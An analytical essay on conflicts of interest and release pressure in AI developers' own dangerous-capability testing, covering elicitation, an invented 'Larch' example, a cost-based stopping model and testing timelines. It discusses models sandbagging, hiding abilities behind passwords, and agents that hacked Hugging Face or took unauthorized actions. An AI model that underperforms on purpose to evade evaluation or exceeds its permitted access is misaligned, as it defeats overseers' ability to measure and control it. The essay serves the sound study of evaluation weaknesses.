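# Conflicts of interest and release pressure in developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities

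## How developers test their own models, and where a test can fall short

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities worry the company, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

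The company that wrote the policy usually runs the tests too. It also earns money from the release, and a bad result can delay it or make it more expensive. This ordinary conflict of interest does not show that any given test is wrong, but it matters because the tests depend heavily on the judgement of the people who run them, and most of the available shortcuts lower the score.

### From threshold to release decision

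*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers work out how a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful activity, try to get the model to do those tasks, and withhold the model if it succeeds.

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model called Larch. The developer's main worry is that a small-time criminal could use Larch to break into company networks. Its safety framework therefore sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. The threshold is the ability to carry out a network attack from start to finish. The safety team can't test this on real companies, so it builds 40 hacking exercises on simulated networks and decides that a model solving 20 or more has reached the threshold. The team spends some weeks trying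 to get Larch to solve as many as it can, and Larch solves 9. The team reports that Larch lacks the ability, managers approve the release, and Larch goes on sale with the standard safeguards.

The team has made an inability claim, which is an argument that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. If Larch had solved 23 exercises, the team would have had a positive finding. A result of 17 would also count as one if the team felt it could no longer rule out that Larch had reached the threshold.

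OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. In 2026, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The threshold definitions may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

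The procedure assumes that if testers cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, the model cannot do the real tasks they stand in for. Developers seldom state this assumption, and it can fail because the proxy tasks are badly chosen. If a criminal could get into a network by having Larch write convincing emails to employees, and none of the 40 exercises involves email, then a score of 9 has little bearing on the danger. The assumption can also fail because the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can.

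### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The same model can fail an exercise when a tester asks a plain question and solve it when the tester supplies better instructions, some software and a few more tries. Testing that stops short of the model's best is called under-elicitation, and it produces a measured ability lower than what others could draw out.

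Prompting is the method that needs the fewest resources. Testers reword the request, give worked examples or tell the model to break the problem into steps. They can also give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and "scaffolding", software that feeds results back to the model and lets it work through a long task. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, lists further techniques, such as generating many answers and picking the best, or having several copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which methods of this kind improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

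Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and in a test score a refusal counts the same as an inability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss meant for release scored zero on one set of biology questions because it would not answer them. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio worked with a similar model in late 2026, an unreleased variant without biological safeguards that OpenAI supplied.

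The most laborious method is task-specific fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on one dangerous task or domain to see how good the model can become at it. Wallace and colleagues did this by collecting biology data, training the model to use a web browser, and rewarding it for correct answers.

Experimental evidence suggests that whether a test finds an ability depends partly on the method used. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked on the models whose ability was hardest to recover. The experiment shows that prompting can fail completely where further training succeeds, but not how often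 this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When Larch solves 9 of 40 exercises, the developer knows that it can solve at least 9. The 31 failures are much weaker evidence of what Larch can't do, because a better prompt or tool might have turned some of them into successes. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. To claim that Larch lacks the ability, the developer needs an upper bound, which means knowing that no relevant user could get Larch to solve 20.

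A model's test score can be far below what it would achieve with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that exploited 5% of a class of software flaws in one benchmark. After another team built better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Larch scored 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, against a threshold of 50%. The inability claim therefore holds only if better elicitation would add less than 27.5 percentage points, compared with the 66 it added for GPT-4 Turbo on a single attempt.

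Developers know that their tests can understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, the safety document published with that product, reports hacking results that put the model below the High threshold and notes that these results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Both statements can be true, but concluding from a lower bound that the model is below the threshold requires a further argument about how much stronger elicitation would have added, and that argument depends on the developer's judgement.

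Conflicts of interest were easier to avoid when tests were so hard that models came nowhere near passing, but such tests are becoming less available. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, writing in a personal capacity, noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous ability in earlier models. For one threshold, automating the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model had reached it, and they said no. They may well have been right, but a survey of a developer's own employees is highly exposed to conflicts of interest.

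### How good the testers have to be

For misuse by people, the upper bound only has to cover what attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could conceivably do. The developer wants to show that *A*, the best score any relevant attacker could reach, is below the threshold *T*. If the testers reach a score of *s* and are at least as good at elicitation as the attackers, then *A* ≤ *s*, so *s* < *T* is enough to show that *A* < *T*.

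*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares the "labor and skills" of the test team (the "red team") with those of the human adversaries it stands in for, to judge whether the team is more capable. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled, so their failure is decent evidence that the terrorists would fail too.

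Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs at eliciting a model's dangerous capabilities but might not match a nation state, whose abilities are classified. Testers can partly compensate with access that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models and fine-tuning, provided nobody steals the model. They lose that advantage with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Elicitation methods also improve after release, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine learning research community. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can at least rerun the tests as methods improve.

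When the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, there is no human attacker to compare with. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would then have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and that nobody currently knows how to show that they have.

Developers do not always compare their own elicitation with that of potential attackers, even when they could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they justify their elicitation as strong enough to match such attackers'. One company got half marks for a framework that lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but contains no argument that the effort would match any particular attacker's.

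### What the testers get to decide

A developer makes dozens of small decisions when testing a model against a threshold. METR (2024) offers guidelines for making them but calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". For most of the decisions below, there is a legitimate reason to choose the option that takes fewer resources, but that option tends to give a lower score.

The developer chooses which version of the model to test. Training often continues while the tests run, so the tested version may be weaker than the one customers get. METR advises using the highest-performing version available. Zvi criticised OpenAI in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* for running its dangerous-capability tests of the 2024 model o1 on an earlier version that followed instructions less well.

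The developer chooses the tools and scaffolding its model gets in a test. METR expects AI companies to have much better scaffolding than the basic versions METR publishes, so a company that tests with a basic version does not measure everything its model can do.

Fine-tuning involves choices about training data and compute. Wallace and colleagues saw early on that their model trailed human experts most at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they built a dataset to address that weakness. A team with less time could reasonably have skipped this step. Wallace and colleagues also set out to imitate an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget, and a smaller assumed budget would have justified a shorter training run. More effort does not always help, though, since scores did not improve when they had many copies of the model vote on each answer.

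A test's result also depends on the number of attempts. Say Larch solves an exercise one time in ten. With a single attempt, the team will most likely record a failure. With twelve independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The 72% figure is more relevant to break-ins, because a criminal who can see whether one has worked can keep trying. In its ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported the success rate given 12 attempts. The length of each attempt matters too. In its protocol for testing autonomous ability, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do the task.

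Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. METR separates "real" failures, where the model reasons wrongly about a hard concept, from "spurious" ones, where it refuses, a bug cuts off its instructions, or it submits an answer without checking it. Testers should fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, for example, the product apparently changed, and the model began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores on two biology tests fell below those of an older model. SecureBio noticed and reported the problem, but a team under time pressure might have recorded the scores as valid.

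Finally, the developer decides when to stop testing. METR's criterion for stopping is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result, and it wants the testers to sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to do so. Whether they know of one depends on how hard they have looked.

Everything in this list can happen without anyone lying. The Larch team could test last month's version with ordinary tools, three attempts per exercise and a week of fine-tuning, and describe all of it accurately. Readers could then at least see what the number means, which they can't do if a developer leaves out the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability with no account of the elicitation is only "a claim about a testing configuration".

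### Three ways to under-measure

Larch may simply be bad at hacking. If it isn't, there are three quite different explanations for its low score.

A test can fall short if the model sandbags, meaning that it underperforms on purpose. The main answer to this technical problem is fine-tuning, which can reward the model for doing its best. Redwood Research points out that this works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, because otherwise the training has nothing to correct. A model that held back on a single important task in the final test might go undetected. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a sufficiently discerning model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so behavioural tests alone give an upper bound on ability only if the model cooperates.

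A developer may also test weakly on purpose. Managers might tell the team to use poor tools, or to train the model to fail the test exercises while keeping the underlying skill. METR's guidelines are meant to make the second method harder. Such deception tends to leave instructions, messages and witnesses, and an honest employee can recognise it and object.

The remaining possibility is that everyone involved is sincere but the company's interest still biases their judgement. Suppose Larch had scored 23 instead of 9, two weeks before a release that a positive finding would disrupt. The team would check carefully whether solutions had leaked into the training data or the scoring script was too generous, and what they found might legitimately lower the score to 18. With a score of 9, they are unlikely to look as hard for errors that made the score too low. Even if every check is honest, the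 errors that remain will mostly be ones that make the model look safe.

Unintentional bias is harder to detect than deception because there may be no instruction to find and nothing for an employee to object to. The team's sincere belief that it tested properly is weak evidence, since it would believe that whether or not it had. Under METR's guidelines, which don't depend on motive, testers should not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, and a significant drop after such changes is evidence of gaming.

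It is much clearer how conflicts of interest could weaken a developer's tests than how often they do. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) attributes the weakness of internal testing to incentives rather than incompetent individuals, and claims that companies scope their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch instead of to find as many failures as possible. It bases this on how companies work and does not measure how far scores fall as a result. Zvi quotes a suggestive remark about o1 from Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who responded to criticism of the test results by explaining that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase ability. A team with that aim has little reason to push for the highest score the model can reach.

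Developers sometimes decide against their own interest. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High capability in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, citing steady improvement over earlier models. But it placed the model below High on hacking, using results it described as probable lower bounds.

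## Estimating what a positive finding would cost the developer

Larch scored 9 out of 40, which cleared it for release. To judge how much reason the company had to look harder for dangerous capabilities, an outsider can compare what it would have lost if Larch had received a bad score of 23 with what it would lose by unknowingly releasing a dangerous Larch. Published safety frameworks give some idea of the first loss, and recent incidents give a rougher idea of the second.

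### What a positive finding sets in motion

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting as of August 2026, a model at the High threshold needs strong security during development and effective safeguards before release. Before using a model with High hacking ability on a large scale internally, OpenAI must also guard against harmful things the model might do on its own initiative. If OpenAI finds Critical ability, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. OpenAI writes those standards itself, so the halt could last a few days or many months.

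OpenAI also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. Under its simpler rule, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added more safeguards.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to pause. In its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic firmly promises a delay only for models able to automate AI research, and only if it has a clear lead in building such a model or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

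If a model reaches the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve protections it already runs, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. A positive finding there would bring little new work. Anthropic plans to do much more if a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and published risk reports with outside review. It acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

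The cost of a positive finding therefore depends heavily on the safeguards the developer has already built. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safety and security measures before its models reach the thresholds in its framework, so it has already paid part of the cost by the time a test comes back positive.

Safeguards also cost money after launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. While preparing its model Astra for release, OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. It also initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That restriction is commercially awkward because OpenAI regards sales for cyber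 defence as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a missed danger costs

If the company releases Larch without knowing that criminals can use it to break into networks, it may face lawsuits and fines, lose customers, and have to pull engineers off other work to contain the damage. People outside the company may lose much more. OpenAI's framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. No developer could pay for a disaster of that size, so its own loss is limited to roughly what the company is worth. Its expected loss is even smaller if investigators might never trace an attack back to the model.

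An incident from July 2026 shows how expensive and disruptive a smaller failure can be. OpenAI agents that were running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It said the security work that followed had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

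Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents at the company, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that it also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. If each engineer costs $1m a year and the move lasted six weeks, both of which are guesses, the labour alone cost about $17m. Anthropic had not missed a danger in a model on sale, so these figures are only a hint of what missing one would cost.

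### A stopping model

A simple model shows how these costs affect the length of testing. Larch either has the dangerous ability or doesn't, and each week the developer decides whether to pay for another week of elicitation. Let *q* be the probability the developer currently assigns to Larch having the ability, and *h* the chance that a week of elicitation finds the ability if Larch has it. *B* is the developer's own loss from releasing Larch without knowing it has the ability, averaged over cases where nothing happens and cases where something terrible does. *C* is the cost to the developer of a positive finding.

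Another week changes the outcome only if the danger exists and that week's work finds it, which has probability *q* × *h*. The developer then pays *C* instead of *B*. Testing is therefore worth continuing only while

*q* × *h* × (*B* − *C*) > the weekly cost.

With invented numbers, let *q* = 0.2, *h* = 0.3, *B* = $250m, *C* = $100m and the weekly cost $5m. The first week is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × $150m = $9m, so the developer tests. Suppose it finds nothing. An empty week is some evidence that Larch is safe, and by Bayes' rule the belief falls to

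*q* × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *q* × *h*) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 0.149.

The second week of testing is worth 0.149 × 0.3 × $150m, or about $6.7m, so the developer tests again. After another week with no finding, *q* is about 0.109 and a third week is worth $4.9m, slightly less than it costs, so the developer stops. Since *q* only falls while nothing turns up, no later week would be worthwhile either.

Seen from the start, the chance that the danger exists and the team misses it is 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098. If Larch really has the ability, two weeks of testing miss it 49% of the time. Changing *B* and *C* changes the answer a great deal:

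| Case | *B* | *C* | Weeks of testing | Chance that the danger exists and testing misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $250m | $100m | 2 | 0.098 |
| *B* is society's whole loss | $2bn | $100m | 10 | 0.006 |
| Safeguards already exist | $250m | $20m | 4 | 0.048 |
| *C* exceeds *B* | $250m | $300m | 0 | 0.2 |

The developer in the starting case bears one eighth of the harm and stops testing after two weeks, which is the right choice if only its own losses count. A developer that bore all of the harm would test for ten weeks. The eight extra weeks would cost about $34m on average, plus about $9m for the extra positive findings they produce, and would avoid about $185m of expected harm.

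When *C* exceeds *B*, the developer would rather not know, and testing would not be worthwhile even if it were free. The developer might still run tests because its framework or its customers require them, but it would gain nothing by running them well.

The developer's decision to test depends as much on its beliefs as on the money. In the starting case, testing pays only while *q* is above about 0.11. A developer that started with an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0.2 would not test at all, and outsiders would struggle to show that 0.1 was unreasonable. Weak methods can also lead a developer not to test. If a week of elicitation had only a 15% chance of finding the danger and still cost $5m, the first week would be worth only $4.5m, so the developer would skip it.

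The risk of a miss is greater if the team overrates its own methods. Suppose it thinks *h* is 0.3 when the true figure is 0.1. It stops after two empty weeks, believing that the chance of danger has fallen to 11%, but with the correct *h* that chance is 17%. The chance of a miss rises from 0.098 to 0.162. Estimates of *h* could easily be this far off, because GPT-4 Turbo did much better at exploiting software flaws once another team had built better scaffolding.

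### What the model leaves out

The model treats every week as equally productive. Real elicitation probably has easy gains at first, then long flat stretches broken by occasional jumps when someone thinks of a better tool. A team in a flat stretch could stop just before a jump.

It also has no false alarms. A real test can make a harmless model look dangerous, and the developer then pays *C* for nothing.

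A developer's losses depend on what it can do after release. If it keeps Larch on its own servers, it can test again later and withdraw it, which lowers *B*. If it releases the weights, it can't withdraw Larch, so *B* should be higher and testing should run longer. The formal model also covers only one release. A company that expects to release twenty more models has a reputation to protect, and a record of inconvenient findings would make its reassuring ones more believable.

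Perhaps the largest simplification is treating the developer as one person with one set of stakes. In practice, the safety team runs the tests but doesn't receive the revenue. I would be surprised if anyone at an AI company has written down a figure for *B*.

 The model is useful for showing which way each cost pushes, and its outputs are not estimates for any real company.

### Firms that would rather not know

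*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses this problem for ordinary products, where firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A duty to disclose helps consumers use what firms already know, but it also discourages firms from investigating, because they can't keep a bad result quiet. The lost information can outweigh the benefit to consumers, which makes voluntary disclosure better for society. The same is true when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equally good for society.

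In the stopping model, the freedom to stay silent lowers *C*, and strict liability raises *B* towards society's whole loss. A safety framework that obliges the developer to act on a finding raises *C*. Anyone judging Anthropic's looser policy therefore faces a trade-off, because a developer that has promised less has less reason to avoid a positive finding, but the finding also does less to protect anyone.

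*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) examines what buyers infer when a seller reports no test results. If sellers have no duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, which pushes sellers to test and publish. But a duty to disclose all results can make "we never tested" believable, since a seller that had tested would have had to report the result. Sellers may then choose not to test.

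Large AI developers can't easily claim that they never tested, because their frameworks commit them to testing, but they can claim that they tested and found nothing. If outsiders see the score but not how hard the company tried to elicit the capability, two weeks of weak elicitation protects the company about as well as never testing protects an ordinary seller, and it looks more responsible.

The analogy has limits. Both papers are theoretical, and in them suspicious buyers discipline a seller because they bear the risk. If a criminal uses Larch to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer. Most of Larch's buyers have no personal reason to care how hard the team looked for dangerous capabilities, so the market pressure that Matthews and Postlewaite describe is probably weaker here than for faulty toasters.

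### Reasons to look anyway

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results are good publicity for developers, because a model that could help with cyberattacks is evidently powerful. Leicht adds that developers can amplify such results by featuring them in their system cards. In the stopping model, this publicity lowers *C*, possibly below zero.

A developer can get publicity from a striking demonstration without concluding that the model has crossed a threshold, which would require it to pay for safeguards. From a purely commercial point of view, the ideal result is therefore frightening but just below the threshold. Leicht's description of developers playing "on the edge" with somewhat scary results fits this, although it rests on an argument about incentives, not a count of cases. The publicity motive is a good reason to doubt that developers hide all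 alarming results, but it gives little reason to trust their judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Employees can also counter release pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that resignations and public warnings from former researchers preceded a discussion of slowing down at OpenAI.

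This pressure does little to prevent weak elicitation, though, because colleagues have nothing to object to when a team stops at 9 after two weeks.

Developers have also started to classify models as dangerous before they have proof. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice, reported. OpenAI has since gone further in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, where it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the tests have shown. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from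 rewards.)

Precautionary classification weakens the incentive to avoid a positive finding. The developer pays for the safeguards whatever the test result, so it no longer saves that money by testing poorly. In the table, this is the row where *C* falls to $20m and testing doubles to four weeks. The benefit applies only to the threshold the developer already assumes the model has reached. A company that treats Larch as High no longer has this reason to avoid a High finding, but it still has one to avoid a Critical finding, which would cost much more.

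It also leaves the developer to decide when it "cannot rule out" a threshold, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent in biology but not in hacking. What counts as an adequate safeguard is unclear too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for hacking as vague and says it is unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. Vague terms make *C* hard for an outsider to estimate, and they let a developer lower it after seeing the result.

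### The Astra finding

The most expensive positive finding that a developer has made public concerned Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

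On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It was also keeping a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them into more secure environments. It restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. By September 11 Astra was on sale, and Siddiqui reported that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

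The case is evidence that developers sometimes report findings that can hurt them. OpenAI announced a doubt before the model was on sale, without waiting for certainty, though it could have handled the matter more quietly. The announcement evidently didn't scare customers away.

This case is a less clean measure of *C* because OpenAI gave two reasons for the August slowdown, the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident, and its September statement ties the two-week pause to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not only a reaction to the breach. The costs most clearly attributable to the finding are the Astra workloads that stayed paused and the restricted access at launch.

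The framework's "halt further development" was also milder in practice than it sounds. OpenAI set stricter controls and stopped only the work that failed to meet them. That may well be a sensible reading of a rule that lasts only until the company has specified its standards. As a result, the Critical finding delayed work by weeks, and the model reached the market within five weeks of the first announcement. A developer that had expected a six-month halt would have overestimated *C* and had too strong a reason to avoid the finding.

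Astra was an easy case for honest testing because its ability was hard to miss. It scored 100% on a benchmark of developing attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Outside the benchmarks, expert testers watched it break out of a hardened browser. With *q* at 0.8, *h* at 0.9 and the other invented numbers unchanged, a week of testing is worth $108m to the developer and costs $5m. The stopping model predicts trouble for AI models in the middle, which have a modest chance of danger that only several weeks of good elicitation would bring out, and we can learn little about those from Astra.

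OpenAI also made its announcement weeks after its agents had broken into another company. Reporters and officials were watching closely and a second failure would have been unusually damaging, so *B* was probably as high as it had ever been.

Anthropic has since accepted delays without a positive finding. On November 30 it said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also pushed back the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a proactive step and not a response to a specific incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A leading developer can evidently survive a delay of some weeks. It is harder to tell from decisions made this far in advance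 whether it would accept a delay because of an ambiguous test score shortly before a scheduled launch.

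## Checking testing time against launch dates and rivals' releases

Outsiders rarely see managers weigh an ambiguous test score against a launch date, but they can sometimes find out how many days the testers had. The time available limits the kinds of elicitation the team could have done.

### What a launch date removes

Suppose the team wants to fine-tune Larch on hacking before release. People familiar with such tests told the Financial Times in 2025 that the work requires outside experts, purpose-made datasets, engineers and computing power, according to the article text reproduced in Goldbach (2025), *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. The article gives no durations, so the times below are guesses.

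| Step | Working days | Needs the final version of Larch? |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check training exercises | 15 | No |
| First training run | 5 | Yes |
| Find weak spots and repair the data | 5 | Yes |
| Second training run | 5 | Yes |
| Run the 40 test exercises, with experts reading the transcripts | 5 | Yes |
| Write the report and get approval | 3 | Yes |

The steps have to happen roughly in this order, because the team needs the exercises before it can train on them and the experts need transcripts to read. The whole programme takes 38 working days, 23 of them after the final version arrives. Running the 40 exercises automatically on the model without fine-tuning takes perhaps two days and the report takes three, so both fit into one working week. If the final version arrives a week before launch, the team will therefore run the automated exercises and skip the fine-tuning, even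 if everyone on it thinks fine-tuning is important.

Spending more only partly solves this. More computers shorten the training runs, but extra experts still have to wait for a trained model. The team can save more time by writing its exercises months ahead and rehearsing the whole recipe on an earlier version. The final version then needs only one training run, the test exercises and the report, which still take 13 working days in total.

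In the stopping model, the weekly cost of testing jumps at the launch date. Another week of testing costs Larch's developer $5m before the date, and after it the developer also loses a week of sales, say $20m. The first week of testing was worth $9m to the developer, so a week like it is worth running before the date but not after, whatever the team has left unfinished. Fine-tuning is also hard to defend during testing, because a week spent writing exercises for it produces no findings, while an automated test returns a score overnight.

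### How long testers have had

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Shortly after the release, the Financial Times (2023) described six months of work by outside testers, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the same period, citing OpenAI's own technical report. One of the testers, the chemical engineer Andrew White, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, then used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The model also found a place to make the compound. OpenAI blocked such answers before the wider release.

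Another GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If that is right, the same people using the same methods would have missed them in a one-week test. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and testers today know much more about where to look. That knowledge helps less with an ability that no earlier model had, which is the kind a threshold test most needs to catch.

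The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. The Post relied on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. According to the article, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that testing had taken a single week and called that sufficient, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to test. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

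The team had prepared for the week by starting dry runs a few weeks earlier and booking human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the stopping model, a fallback like this lowers *C* considerably, because a positive finding no longer cancels the launch. Other developers could copy the idea fairly cheaply. But it doesn't allow time for slow methods, and OpenAI still had to warn its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that there would be little time to read them.

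In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days for evaluations that used to get several months, according to eight people familiar with the company's testing. They blamed competitive pressure from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model then close to release. The article also reported that OpenAI had limited its fine-tuning tests to an older, weaker model. Other coverage, such as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarises the Financial Times report and adds no new sources.

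OpenAI did not dispute that its testing periods had become shorter. It attributed this to more efficient methods, including automated tests, and said it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Days later, OpenAI argued more fully in its Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less additional training, so it releases them more often and wants tests that can keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with a preset score that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also runs occasional "deep dives", such as expert attempts at misuse or laboratory studies, to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing. If a model stays below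 the preset scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action.

This is a partly reasonable defence of short testing windows. Developers can run automated tests on many versions of a model during training, and a week of these tests may cover more than a month of people typing questions. But the automated tests are only as reliable as the slower work that establishes what their scores mean. Suppose experts once confirmed that models solving fewer than 20 of the 40 exercises could not attack a real network. If they did that work two models ago, when the tools around the models were weaker, Larch's score of 9 is less reassuring than if they had done it last month.

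Anthropic has acknowledged that deadlines can hurt elicitation. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and that the delay let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

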